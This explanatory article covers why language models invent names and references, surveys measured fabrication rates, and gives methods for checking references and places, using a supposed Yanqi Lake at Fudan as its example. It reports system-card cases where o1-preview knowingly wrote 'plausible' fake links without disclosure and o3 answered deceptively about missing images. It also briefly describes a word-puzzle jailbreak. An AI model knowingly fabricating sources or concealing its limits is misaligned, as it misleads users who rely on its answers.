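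They also tested things with two names. Gemma answered 11.2 points more accurately when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the entire residual stream from the last token of the common name recovered almost all of the gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The useful information was therefore present at that token, but this feature didn't carry it.

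Broader directions did better, though not consistently. Che and Li made these by averaging the difference between known and unknown names over many examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the unknown-name value produced 89% of the gap in abstention, but removing it closed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. Small effects from removal are ambiguous, because other parts of the model may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

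These results count strongly against the idea that a single feature switches refusals on or off. They count less against the idea that familiarity affects refusals, since the signal may be spread over many features and several tokens. Che and Li did not test Haiku, the model in which Anthropic described groups of features. But Anthropic's edits were also unnaturally strong, so the same doubt applies to them.

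Steering can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the model's normal workings. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder used it to change how models behave when they make up facts about unknown entities. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues developed a way to train the benefits of steering into a model, so that nobody has to intervene while it runs.

### How this could produce a lake at Fudan

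Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for the name of the lake at Fudan University. No published study has traced how a model processes this question, so the following explanation is a hypothesis that extends the Karpathy case.

The chat format first makes a refusal likely, but the familiar name "Fudan University" activates features that weaken the refusal. The model has no fact about a lake at Fudan to recall, yet the wording of the question still makes some names more likely than others, perhaps including Yanqi Lake. Because the refusal has been weakened, the model writes a name.

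The question contains no unfamiliar name, so nothing in it activates the unknown-name features. The same may be true if the user asks where to find Yanqi Lake at Fudan. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found respond to individual names, so there is little reason to expect them to detect a false pairing of two real ones.

The hypothesis can be tested without access to a model's weights. A researcher could ask the model to name the lake on campus at universities that have no lake, ranging from famous to obscure. If recognising a university makes the model answer instead of abstaining, it should invent lakes more often for the famous ones. If it invents them equally often for all the universities, something else must be causing the error.

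### Accepting the premise of the question

The lake question also has a false premise, which gives the model a second way to go wrong. People seldom ask for the name of a lake that doesn't exist, so in ordinary text a name usually follows a question like this. To answer well, the model has to detect the false premise and then contradict the user.

In Haiku, the "can't answer" features are also active when the model corrects or questions a user's premise. A familiar name that suppresses those features might therefore make the model less likely to admit ignorance or point out a false premise. Anthropic's researchers did not test this, but it would explain how mentioning a famous university could make the model more likely to accept a nonexistent lake.

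Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, put 100 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model made up answers to about 70% of them. The researchers attribute this partly to a mechanism that copies the prominent name in the question into the answer. Gemma often began with words like "The capital of Norlandia is", which imply that Norlandia is a real country and leave only the name of a city to fill in.

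### Keeping to a name once it is written

Because a model's software draws each token at random, an answer sometimes starts with an unlikely name. If a model has a 5% chance of starting its answer with "Yanqi" and a much higher chance of saying that Fudan has no lake, about one answer in twenty will start with "Yanqi". That word is then part of the text the model continues, so "Lake" is almost certain to come next, perhaps followed by a location on campus and a date of construction. The model can correct the name later, but it can't delete it.

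The best evidence here of how firmly a model sticks to what it has started comes from a different kind of error. In the Transformer Circuits Thread study, researchers disguised a request for bomb-making instructions as a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle and began to comply, then refused after one sentence. Just after its opening words, it still had about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. Further into the sentence, it was very likely to continue until it reached a full stop or a comma.

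Features that respond to the start of a new sentence helped produce the word "However", which began the refusal. Asking Haiku to leave out punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective. The researchers concluded that grammar and consistency with the text so far can hold back a refusal.

This is only indirect evidence about invented names, because an invented lake isn't a safety violation. If the same pattern holds, a model that has written a false name is most likely to correct it at the start of the next sentence. A web address contains no sentence breaks, so the model doesn't reach one until it has written the whole address.

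### Whether models invent knowingly

A person who knowingly makes something up believes one thing and says another. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but researchers can test whether a model's internal activity or written reasoning already contains information that a name is invented when the model produces it.

OpenAI's o1-preview writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The *o1 system card*, a safety report OpenAI published in September 2024, describes how GPT-4o checked 102,443 of these chains for signs of deception and flagged 0.79% of them. OpenAI classed 389 cases, or 0.38% of the total, as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the chain contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was wrong. These came mainly from requests for articles, websites, books and similar sources that the model couldn't look up.

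In one case, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and should therefore "format plausible ones". It then listed a dozen nonexistent references, with links and descriptions, and didn't mention that it couldn't retrieve real addresses.

The December version, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), covered the full o1 model and reported 43 such cases, or 0.04%. Requests for references were again the main source. One answer cited a 2018 paper on X-ray optics, with authors, journal, volume and page numbers, but OpenAI couldn't find it in a quick search.

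These percentages don't measure how often the models invented references when asked for them, because most of the prompts may have asked for something else. The prompts were also synthetic, and GPT-4o could detect an invention only when the chain of thought revealed it. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small validation set, so it may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

A chain of thought can also misdescribe what the model did. OpenAI warned that chains may not be faithful. In an example from Anthropic's work on Haiku, the model was asked for the cosine of 23423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The attribution graph suggested that it was guessing. The brownie example is harder to dismiss because the chain of thought was part of the text that the model continued, so the note about plausible links made fake links more likely to follow, whether or not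 it reflected anything like a belief.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one reason for this behavior is that reinforcement learning can reward a confident answer when the grader misses the error, even if the model's own reasoning expressed doubt. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. When asked about images that OpenAI had removed from the prompt, the previous reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model. When the browsing tools were broken, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for the GPT-5 model.

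Galeone and colleagues looked for the same gap between information and behavior inside Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier using the residual stream could perfectly separate 50 questions about fake things from 50 about real ones. Yet when the researchers steered the model with the average difference between the two groups, it refused less often and invented more. They also found a feature that was active on unfamiliar names, but amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change refusals.

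The test set was small, and names like Norlandia sound made up, so the classifier may have detected the sound of the names rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Galeone and colleagues reply that a similar signal separated obscure real names from common ones. They got better results with a direction partway towards one that promotes refusals. In a separate test, this direction made the model refuse 73% of questions about obviously fake names and 60% of those about more plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora.

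This evidence supports "it can tell and answers anyway" for some inventions. A missing image is apparent from the prompt, and o1-preview's reasoning included a statement that it had no way to look up links. In small models, an unfamiliar name also produces a measurable signal, but this often does not prevent an answer. "It cannot tell" remains a better explanation when the subject is familiar and only one detail is missing, as with the lake at Fudan. A signal that the university is familiar does not show whether it has a lake, and the studies of known and unknown names did not test for a signal about the lake itself.

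OpenAI's results fit that distinction, at least for its larger models. On SimpleQA without web access, where a model has to rely on its memory, the GPT-5 reasoning model answered 40% of questions incorrectly, compared with 46% for o3. That improvement is far smaller than the one for missing images. GPT-5-mini often abstained on the same test, which shows that training can also make a model abstain when it doesn't remember the answer. However, this smaller model answered only 22% of questions correctly, so there were many more answers it didn't know.

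## How often references are invented, and which to check first

Measured rates of invented references range from 3%, for web links from a chatbot with a search tool, to 98%, for biomedical papers that a very small model named from memory. The rate depends on the model, whether it could search, what the user asked for and what the researchers counted as invented.

### Links from models that search the web

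In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems gave in answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight of the systems were chatbots with a search tool, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. All ten date from 2025 or earlier.

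Software requested each address. The researchers counted a link as dead if the server didn't respond or returned any error except 403, which many publishers return to automated visitors even though the page exists. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link was stale. If it had none, they classed the link as hallucinated.

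| System | Links tested | Dead (%) | Dead and never archived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
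| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |

The two agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the chatbots. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight chatbots did. The higher combined rate is therefore better evidence about Google's agent than about agents in general.

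The four GPT chatbots gave about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If all the links had come from real search results, a few should have pointed to pages that once existed but have since disappeared. The lack of archived copies suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses from memory, although outsiders can't inspect the search systems to confirm this.

Rao and colleagues shouldn't call their rates lower bounds, because a real page that the archive never copied counts as hallucinated, which pushes the rate up. They also left out 13 of the 23 systems in the data set. Three of the 13 had hallucination rates of 100%, apparently because they hadn't searched the web. The 3–13% range is a fair estimate for systems that search.

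A second test compared 32 academic and professional fields, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In healthcare, 17.4% of Claude's links were dead, compared with 5.3% of Gemini's. These percentages include stale links, and the researchers took the addresses from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers, so they are better evidence of where search results go out of date than of where models invent links.

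The researchers also gave the three models a link checker, urlhealth, to use before finishing their answers. On 435 questions, dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The checker couldn't classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, ran the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged.

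### References written from memory

Rates are much higher when a model can't search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. They counted an answer as invented if they could not find its title in any of four large indexes. By that definition, 55.4% of 24,518 responses were invented. The figure was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026.

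Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%. Opus 4.8 therefore gave fewer false references overall, but each reference it gave was more likely to be false.

Many references to real papers also had wrong details. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses. Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references, and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Across all the models, references to such papers nearly always had the right journal and year. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses, and GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%.

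The newest models in the test came out in May 2026, and the other studies here include no later ones. Chatbots released since then may invent references at different rates.

### Obscure subjects and recent years

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders. They searched several databases for every reference, and checked the relevant journal issue before calling one invented. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references for major depression, which is widely known and heavily studied. It invented 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has the smallest literature of the three. This fits the expectation that models invent more about subjects their training text seldom covers.

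The real references showed a similar pattern. For depression, 41 of 64 were free of errors, compared with 10 of 34 for body dysmorphic disorder. Narrowing the question had less consistent effects. For binge eating disorder, invented references were more common in a review of digital treatments than in a general overview (46% against 17%), but for body dysmorphic disorder they were less common. GPT-4o wrote each review only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

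How often a model invents references can also vary widely within one specialty. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned search off and asked three models for ten papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injuries, with instructions not to fabricate anything. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull but nine of its ten on brain monitoring. Across all ten topics, it invented 50% of its references, compared with 27% for GPT-5.3 and 8% for DeepSeek-V3.

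There is less evidence on local subjects. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) mentions an earlier test of four models in which more than 80% of references were invented when the prompt concerned a lower-income country. Naser credits this to Mugaanyi and colleagues, but Linardon and colleagues describe that study as a comparison of the sciences with the humanities using only GPT-3.5. The finding probably belongs to a 2025 paper by Kim, Kipchumba and Min on geographic variation, which would make Naser's citation an example of how people also attach real findings to the wrong paper.

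The risk is clearer for recent publications. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models list papers in 40 areas of computer science. The models invented 27.61% of the references dated 2000 and 98.75% of those dated 2025. They were released in late 2024 and 2025, so their training data included few papers from 2025, if any. For newer models, the worst years are presumably later.

The wording of a request can have the same effect. In Naser's audit of ten models, the models invented 74.1% of the references they gave when asked for "recent and influential" work, against 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work. Both rates are well above the roughly 42% for all the prompts together, so the gap between them matters more than the rates themselves. All ten models invented a larger share of references when asked for recent work.

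In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked language models for papers from a set range of years, typically the five up to 2025. This cut the share of Claude Sonnet's references that they could confirm from 38.1% to 11.9%. Fewer than 2% of its references fell outside the requested years, so checking only the dates would not have revealed the problem.

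### Identifiers that lead to the wrong paper

A working DOI is weak evidence that a reference is real. Linardon and colleagues found DOIs on 33 of GPT-4o's invented references. Twelve didn't work, and the other 21 opened real papers on unrelated subjects. The DOI was also the detail most often wrong on real references. It was wrong in 38% of the real references that included one. Topaz and colleagues saw a reference with the correct title of an immunotherapy paper and the identifier of an economics paper.

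A missing identifier is a slight warning sign. In Seifi and Seyfi's sample, 54.1% of the invented references had no identifier, compared with 26.0% of the rest. By those figures, about 45% of the references without an identifier were invented, as were about 20% of those with one, so both kinds need a search.

### Why the rates can't be lined up

DeepSeek-V3.1 invented 14.2% of its references in GhostCite and 28.9% in Naser's audit. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was higher in GhostCite (45.8%) than in the audit (33.5%). The two studies used different tasks and definitions, so no single correction would make their results agree.

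| Study | What the models had to do | What counted as invented | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Fill a gap in a biomedical passage | No indexed paper with that title | 10.2–98.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, GhostCite | List papers in a field of computer science | No close match for the title in databases or on the web | 14.2–94.9 |
| Naser | List papers in one of four fields | A score below 80 out of 100 for title, authors and year | 11.4–56.8 |
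| Zhao and colleagues | Write a paragraph with five references | A score below 0.60 out of 1, mostly for the title | 15.7–44.2 |
| Seifi and Seyfi | List ten papers from 2020 or later | Two experts could find no such publication | 8–50 |
| Linardon and colleagues | Write a literature review | No real work closely matching title and authors | 19.9 |

If a model gives the exact title of a real paper but gets the authors and year wrong, Topaz and colleagues would count the reference as real. In Naser's audit, the title is worth 60 points and the other details 40, so the same reference would score only 60 and count as invented.

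Unresolved references can affect the rate even more. With no limit on years, Zhao and colleagues confirmed 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references, classed 15.7% as invented and left 46.2% unresolved. Counting every unresolved reference as invented would raise the rate of invention to 61.9%. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references from the four models by hand and found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, but they still couldn't settle the other 15.

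The rates also apply only to answers that contain references. Naser asked the models 3,030 questions without requesting sources, and none of the answers included a formal reference.

Invention rates for early chatbots are also hard to compare with those for newer models. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 636 references in short papers on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, Chelli and colleagues (2024) studied references for medical reviews and found that GPT-4 had invented 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%. GPT-5.3's 27% in neurocritical care came from a task that was narrower and limited to recent papers, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models have got worse since 2023.

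Chatbots can now search, and a few models now sometimes decline to give a reference. Models working from memory alone have improved unevenly. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references, down from 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, at 56.8% against 48.8%.

### What search changes

HalluHard showed with Claude Opus 4.5 that search mostly prevents invented sources but does less to prevent citations of real sources that don't support the claim. Rao and colleagues report that the people who made their 100 questions found a milder problem, with cited pages supporting the claims 78% of the time for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% for Claude with search.

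A model can also find the right paper but get its details wrong. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With web search, the model returned a fully correct reference 28.2% of the time. It found nothing in 30.1% of cases and chose the wrong paper in 18.6%, often because the description fitted several. Another 6.7% had false details, such as "Manal Abu Hammad" for the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad. When software instead copied each record from a database, 82.7% were fully correct and none had false details.

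Turning on search doesn't guarantee fewer invented references. In GhostCite, Xu and colleagues enabled online search and step-by-step reasoning together in 13 models and found no consistent effect, possibly because some models still wrote their lists from memory.

### What to check first

A sensible order depends on how likely a name is to be false and how much harm it would do. A 5% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $500. A 50% chance of a mistake that costs $100 to fix is an expected loss of $50, so the less doubtful name should come first. With that in mind, this order fits the evidence:

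1. Check any name on which money, safety or a legal filing depends. No model in the biomedical test was fully correct in more than 54.6% of its responses, so none is reliable enough to make this check unnecessary.
2. Check references from an answer written without search. HalluHard's reference errors were more than five times as common without it. Links alone don't prove that a model searched, as the GPT chatbots' unarchived addresses suggest.
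3. Check works from the last year or two. GhostCite's rate for 2025 papers was close to 100%, and asking for recent work raised the rate for every model in Naser's audit.
4. Check obscure subjects. GPT-4o's rate of invented references was almost five times as high on the two less familiar disorders as on depression.
5. Check local places, such as a campus lake. The support for this is indirect, since none of these studies measured invented place names. It rests on the reported rate for lower-income countries and on the general problem with rare facts.
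6. Check exact identifiers and full author lists, even for famous works. These are often wrong on real papers, but the error usually does less harm because the title still leads to the work.

A name that fits several of these descriptions should be checked sooner. Suppose a student is planning a birdwatching trip in Shanghai, and a chatbot with search turned off suggests five things: meeting at Yanqi Lake on the Fudan campus, a 2025 paper on herons in the city's parks, the web address of a local club's bird counts, a 2010 review of urban birds that lists five authors and a DOI, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962).

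The lake comes first because the student is about to pay for a coach to a place that only the chatbot has mentioned. The heron paper is second because it is recent and narrow. The club's web address is third. It is local and has to be exact, but a dead link would waste only a few minutes. The review is fourth because it is older and on a broader subject, so the likelier problems are its DOI and last four authors. *Silent Spring* is last because it is one of the best-known books on the environment.

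If the chatbot had searched the web and linked to the heron paper, the student could check it after the club's address. But the student would still have to read the paper before citing it, because search is much better at finding real papers than at making sure they support the claim.

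## Checking one reference or one place by hand

A check has to use a source outside the model's answer, because true and invented details can appear in the same sentence. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* gave its classical Chinese model a false opening in which Zhang Qian, a Han dynasty envoy, presents the art of flight. The model's continuation called him Marquis of Bowang, a title the real Zhang Qian held. A reader who looked up only the title would find it in histories of the period, but would still need to check the flight separately.

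### Five steps for a reference

These steps run roughly from quickest to slowest. Once you find the work itself, you can skip to the last step. Software can do the first two steps for a long list.

1. Look up the identifier. The DOI Foundation's website forwards a DOI to the publisher's page, where you can compare the title and authors with the reference. If they match, the work exists. If the page shows a different work, the DOI is wrong, but the paper may still be real. A DOI that leads nowhere may be invented, mistyped or too new to work yet. Books have an ISBN instead. Multiply the digits of a 13-digit ISBN alternately by 1 and 3 and add the results, and the total should be a multiple of ten. A number that fails this test contains a mistake, but a random number passes one time in ten.

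2. Search for the exact title. Put it in quotation marks and try a scholarly index, then the open web. If nothing appears, drop the quotation marks and combine the least common words with the first author's surname, because one wrong word defeats an exact search. The publisher's page or a library's copy proves that the work exists, but a page that only repeats the reference doesn't. An empty result means more for a recent article in English than for an old book or a report in another language, which many indexes leave out.

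3. Open the journal issue and read its contents list. This is the best test for showing that a reference is false, because the list should be complete. If another article occupies the stated pages, the reference is wrong as written. Sometimes the numbers contradict each other. If a journal publishes one volume a year and reached volume 40 in 2010, its 2022 volume should be 52, not 47. The paper could still be in another issue or another journal. Many online journals also use article numbers instead of page ranges, and supplements may have separate contents lists.

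4. Look at the author's publication list, on a personal page, a university profile or a CV. If the title is there with a different year or journal, the model probably got the details of a real work wrong. If it's missing, that counts for a lot on a complete, current list and for little on one headed "selected publications". Make sure the list belongs to the right person, especially if the name is common. If the paper matters and you still can't find it, write to the author.

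5. Open the source and find the claim. Search the text for the number or an unusual term, then check that the population, period and units are the same. Check too that the finding is the paper's own and not its summary of someone else's work. If the claim isn't there, the citation doesn't support it, although the claim may still be true.

A Chinese video maker tried several of these steps on DeepSeek's references, according to *中國 AI DeepSeek 幻覺嚴重*, an article on a Taiwanese technology site. She had asked DeepSeek for a script about chewing and the ageing brain, based on research data. It wrote that older people who chewed more than 30 times a day had a 42% lower risk of cognitive decline after three years, and named a source. She had already read about the subject and didn't recognise the finding, so she searched a literature site for the keywords and the journal's name, but found nothing.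 DeepSeek later gave her three papers with titles, journals and DOIs. She couldn't find those titles either, and the DOIs belonged to other papers.

Any one of these results could have an innocent explanation, such as a mistyped DOI or an incomplete index. But all three papers have titles that can't be found and DOIs that belong to other papers. That is unlikely to happen by accident three times, so invention is by far the best explanation. Checking the contents lists of the three journals would remove most of the remaining doubt.

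### Court cases and archive records

The names of the people involved don't prove that a court case is real. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers, describes a legal document for which a model invented the precedents along with their judges, plaintiffs and defendants. The citation is a better place to start. An American citation usually gives the volume of a series of law reports and the page where the case begins, so you can open the volume and see which case is there. England's higher courts number their judgments within each year, so a number above that year's last can't be right.

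Many decisions never appear in printed reports, so a missing case may still be in the court's docket, its register of cases, which a reader can search by number and by party. A docket number that belongs to different parties is strong evidence that the reference is wrong. Finding nothing is weaker evidence if the case is old, because its records may exist only on paper, or if a judge has sealed it. If the case is real, the reader can look in the decision for any words the model quoted and check whether a later court overruled it.

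A reference to an archive record should name the institution, the collection and a box, folder or shelf number. The checker first confirms that the institution holds the collection, then looks for its inventory, called a finding aid. Many finding aids describe whole boxes instead of single letters, so a letter's absence from one is weak evidence that the letter doesn't exist. A reference to box 31 of a collection with 12 boxes is wrong as written, though archivists do renumber collections. Often the only way to settle the matter is to ask an archivist to look in the box, and until then the verdict is "not found".

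### Looking for Yanqi Lake at Fudan

Checking a place takes four steps: searching a map and a gazetteer, looking at the institution's own map, finding dated photographs and accounts by people who were there, and asking someone local.

The first step is best done in the local language and script, because Latin letters lose information that Chinese characters keep. For example, "Yanqi" is also the usual spelling of 焉耆, a county in Xinjiang. The lake's Chinese name is 雁栖湖, and 雁栖 means roughly "wild geese rest". A river and a town in Beijing's Huairou District have the same name, so it clearly belongs to that area. 燕栖湖, with the character for "swallow" from Fudan's Yan Garden, is also worth trying in case a campus pond has a similar name. The location of the lake in the results matters as well as the number of results, because even a thousand pages about a lake in Beijing are no evidence of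 one in Shanghai.

Searching for the lake and the university together can mislead. A search for 雁栖湖 with 复旦 ("Fudan") turned up BIMSA's *Topology of Complex Systems* (2024), a seminar announcement from a mathematics institute in Beijing whose Chinese name, 北京雁栖湖应用数学研究院, includes the lake's name. A page like this could easily mention a visitor from Fudan, but that wouldn't mean the lake is in Shanghai.

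The next place to look is the university's own map. Fudan has four campuses, Handan, Fenglin, Jiangwan and Zhangjiang (Fudan University, 2025), so looking at only the main one isn't enough. Fudan's *Gateway for Visitors* lists a campus map and campus views, and a Fudan handbook of online services lists a digital map. These maps are the best single test because a university has good reason to label its own lakes.

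Fudan's newspaper also shows that the university has a lake. *传承两代复旦情 校园有座李兆基图书馆* (丁 and 祝, 2025) describes a library beside 日湖 (Ri Hu, or "Sun Lake") on the Jiangwan campus. So a question about the name of Fudan's lake has a true answer, and a chatbot that replied "Fudan has no lake" would also be wrong. Another article on the same newspaper page recommends two gardens, 曦园 (Xi Yuan) and 燕园 (the Yan Garden), to students who want to read aloud. Neither article mentions 雁栖湖.

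Photographs and first-hand accounts are less complete than a map. Zhou's photo tour of Fudan shows no lake, even though Ri Hu is on the campus. A student's essay in *复旦大学学生优秀英语作文选评*, a collection of English compositions from Fudan, describes a Lotus Pond at the centre of Xi Yuan, but the essay is undated, so we can't tell from it whether the pond is still there.

The date of an account matters because Fudan has moved, and an old account may describe a former site. From 1913 to 1922 Fudan occupied a memorial hall in Xujiahui, another part of Shanghai. An article in Fudan University's newspaper describes a large pond there, with a zigzag bridge and lotus flowers. The university moved to Chongqing during the war with Japan and returned to Shanghai in 1946, according to Zdic's *复旦大学*, which reprints an entry from the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike. A lake in a memoir of Fudan could therefore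 be in another city, although none of these sites is near Huairou.

For the last step, the visitor page gives a telephone number for the university's reception, and a student or local guide could also help. An open question, such as "What are the lakes and ponds on each campus called?", is better than asking where Yanqi Lake is, because a helpful person may respond to that by sending you to the nearest pond.

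The well-known Yanqi Lake is in Huairou, so it is certainly not at Fudan. Fudan very likely has no smaller lake or pond with the same name, since none of the Fudan sources above mentions one, but those sources don't list every pond. Checking the official maps for all four campuses or asking the reception would settle it. Until someone does that, the accurate wording is "no Yanqi Lake found at Fudan". That is enough reason for the student planning a birdwatching trip not to pay for the coach.

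### Checking a paragraph from LLMpedia

LLMpedia has a second article on Fudan, which Meta's Llama 3.3-70B wrote without retrieval. Its three-sentence paragraph about the campus contains eleven claims worth checking.

The opening sentence puts the campus in Yangpu District and gives its area as over 2 million square metres. Zdic's entry gives a similar figure, 2.4499 million square metres in May 2017, but for the whole university. Some of that land is outside Yangpu. SmartShanghai, a city guide, lists *Fudan University (Fenglin Lu Campus)* in Xuhui District, *Fudan University (Zhangjiang Lu Campus)* in Pudong and *Fudan University (Jiangwan Campus)* in Yangpu. The model seems to have given the total area of all four campuses as the area of one.

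The museum is real. Xinmin Weekly (2025) describes its three halls, one of which dates from 1933 and was recently restored to its original appearance. The gymnasium is harder to judge, because Fudan has more than one. Fudan University's newspaper describes a reunion in 正大体育馆 (the Zhengda Gymnasium), and the university's *十年，百年复旦校园焕发新活力* (2022) mentions another gymnasium at Jiangwan. A reader could look for the stadium in the chapter on sports venues in the university's guide to campus services.

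| Claim in the paragraph | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The campus is in Yangpu | Partly right | True of Handan and Jiangwan only |
| It covers over 2 million square metres | Misapplied | The figure fits the whole university |
| Fudan University Library | Real | Fudan has several library buildings, including the one by Ri Hu |
| Fudan University Museum | Real | Xinmin Weekly names its halls |
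| Fudan University Stadium | Not found | There may be a sports ground with another name |
| Fudan University Gymnasium | Real, but a loose name | At least two buildings fit |
| Hosts the Shanghai International Film Festival | Not confirmed | The festival's venue lists would settle it |
| Hosts the Chinese National Games | Not confirmed | Venue lists for the years when Shanghai was host would settle it |
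| Close to Tongji University | Right | Tongji's main campus is also in Yangpu |
| Close to Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Misleading | Its main campus is in Minhang, across the city |
| Accessible by metro | Right | Line 10 stops about 20 minutes' walk from the main campus |

None of the named buildings is clearly invented. The errors come from combining real things wrongly, so they are hard to find by searching for the names. The claims about events are the most doubtful. Shanghai, the festival and the gymnasium are all real, but the festival may never have used the gymnasium.

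The LLMpedia article by DeepSeek V3.2 has a different campus paragraph, which names neither Ri Hu nor Yanqi Lake. It describes Guanghua Tower as a historic landmark. The tower is real, since Fudan University (2024) announced an art exhibition on its second floor, but the building opened only in 2005. Searching for its name would confirm that it exists but wouldn't reveal that the description is wrong.

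### Results that mislead

Some catalogue entries exist only because another work cited the title. Google Scholar labels an entry "citation" when its software found a reference to the work but not the work itself. An invented paper can get such an entry if somebody cites it, so an entry proves that a work exists only if it leads to the document or to a library that holds it. The OECD's *AI-Generated References Lead to Academic Scandal at University of Hong Kong* (2025) describes academic work with many invented references, any of which could have ended up in a catalogue. The OECD marks this summary as AI-generated, so its details, such as the description of the work as a doctoral thesis, also need checking.

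Pages written by a model can look like independent sources. GPTKB presents 78 statements about Fudan University in database format, including its coordinates and student numbers. Its developers extracted the statements from a GPT model, but the page labels only the picture as AI-created. The page lists the writer Lu Xun as an alumnus, although he left China to study in Japan three years before Fudan opened. Other pages are easier to spot. *The Fudan University Jiangwan Campus map shows a surprising path* appears in searches for a campus map, but its text moves on to Kansas Wesleyan University and the University of California, Los Angeles. Even a real business can publish such a page, as a tour company did with nonexistent hot springs at Weldborough in Tasmania. People also plant false names on purpose, such as the made-up disease bixonimania. It helps to look for a named author, a date and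 some sign that the author went to the place or held the document.

A second chatbot that agrees with the first may have learned from the same text or found the same page. *New sources of inaccuracy* recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Another chatbot that found the story could have made the same mistake. A second chatbot is more useful for finding documents, which you then have to read yourself.

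Asking the same model whether it was right is no better. The video maker asked DeepSeek for the full English title of a source that supposedly showed that chewing prevents dementia better than aerobic exercise. DeepSeek correctly withdrew the claim and wrote that it had found no such paper, but then it offered the three papers with borrowed DOIs as "more authoritative" evidence.

Models can also persist in an error. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) sorted 87 comments about hallucination problems, nearly a quarter of which concerned incorrect or nonexistent sources. Some students said that repeated prompting did not get the model to the right answer. Others had seen models contradict themselves, apologise or agree with the user. A model may apologise only because the user sounded doubtful. Telling a model to answer only if it knows can also fail, as it did when Kalai and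 colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday.

Variant spellings cause the opposite mistake by making real things look invented. 李兆基, the Hong Kong property developer who paid for the library beside Ri Hu, is Li Zhaoji in the standard spelling of Mandarin but Lee Shau-kee in the Cantonese spelling that English-language sources use. A search for one can miss pages that use the other. Likewise, someone who searches for "Zibing Building", DeepSeek's spelling, could conclude that the Zibin Building doesn't exist.

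Translated titles cause the same trouble. A bibliography in English may translate the title of a Chinese paper that has no official English title, so an exact search for the translation fails. You can find the original title and search for it in both simplified and traditional characters (雁栖湖 and 雁棲湖 for the lake). If you can't find the original title, you can search for the author's name in the original script and read through the results.

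### When "not found" means "does not exist"

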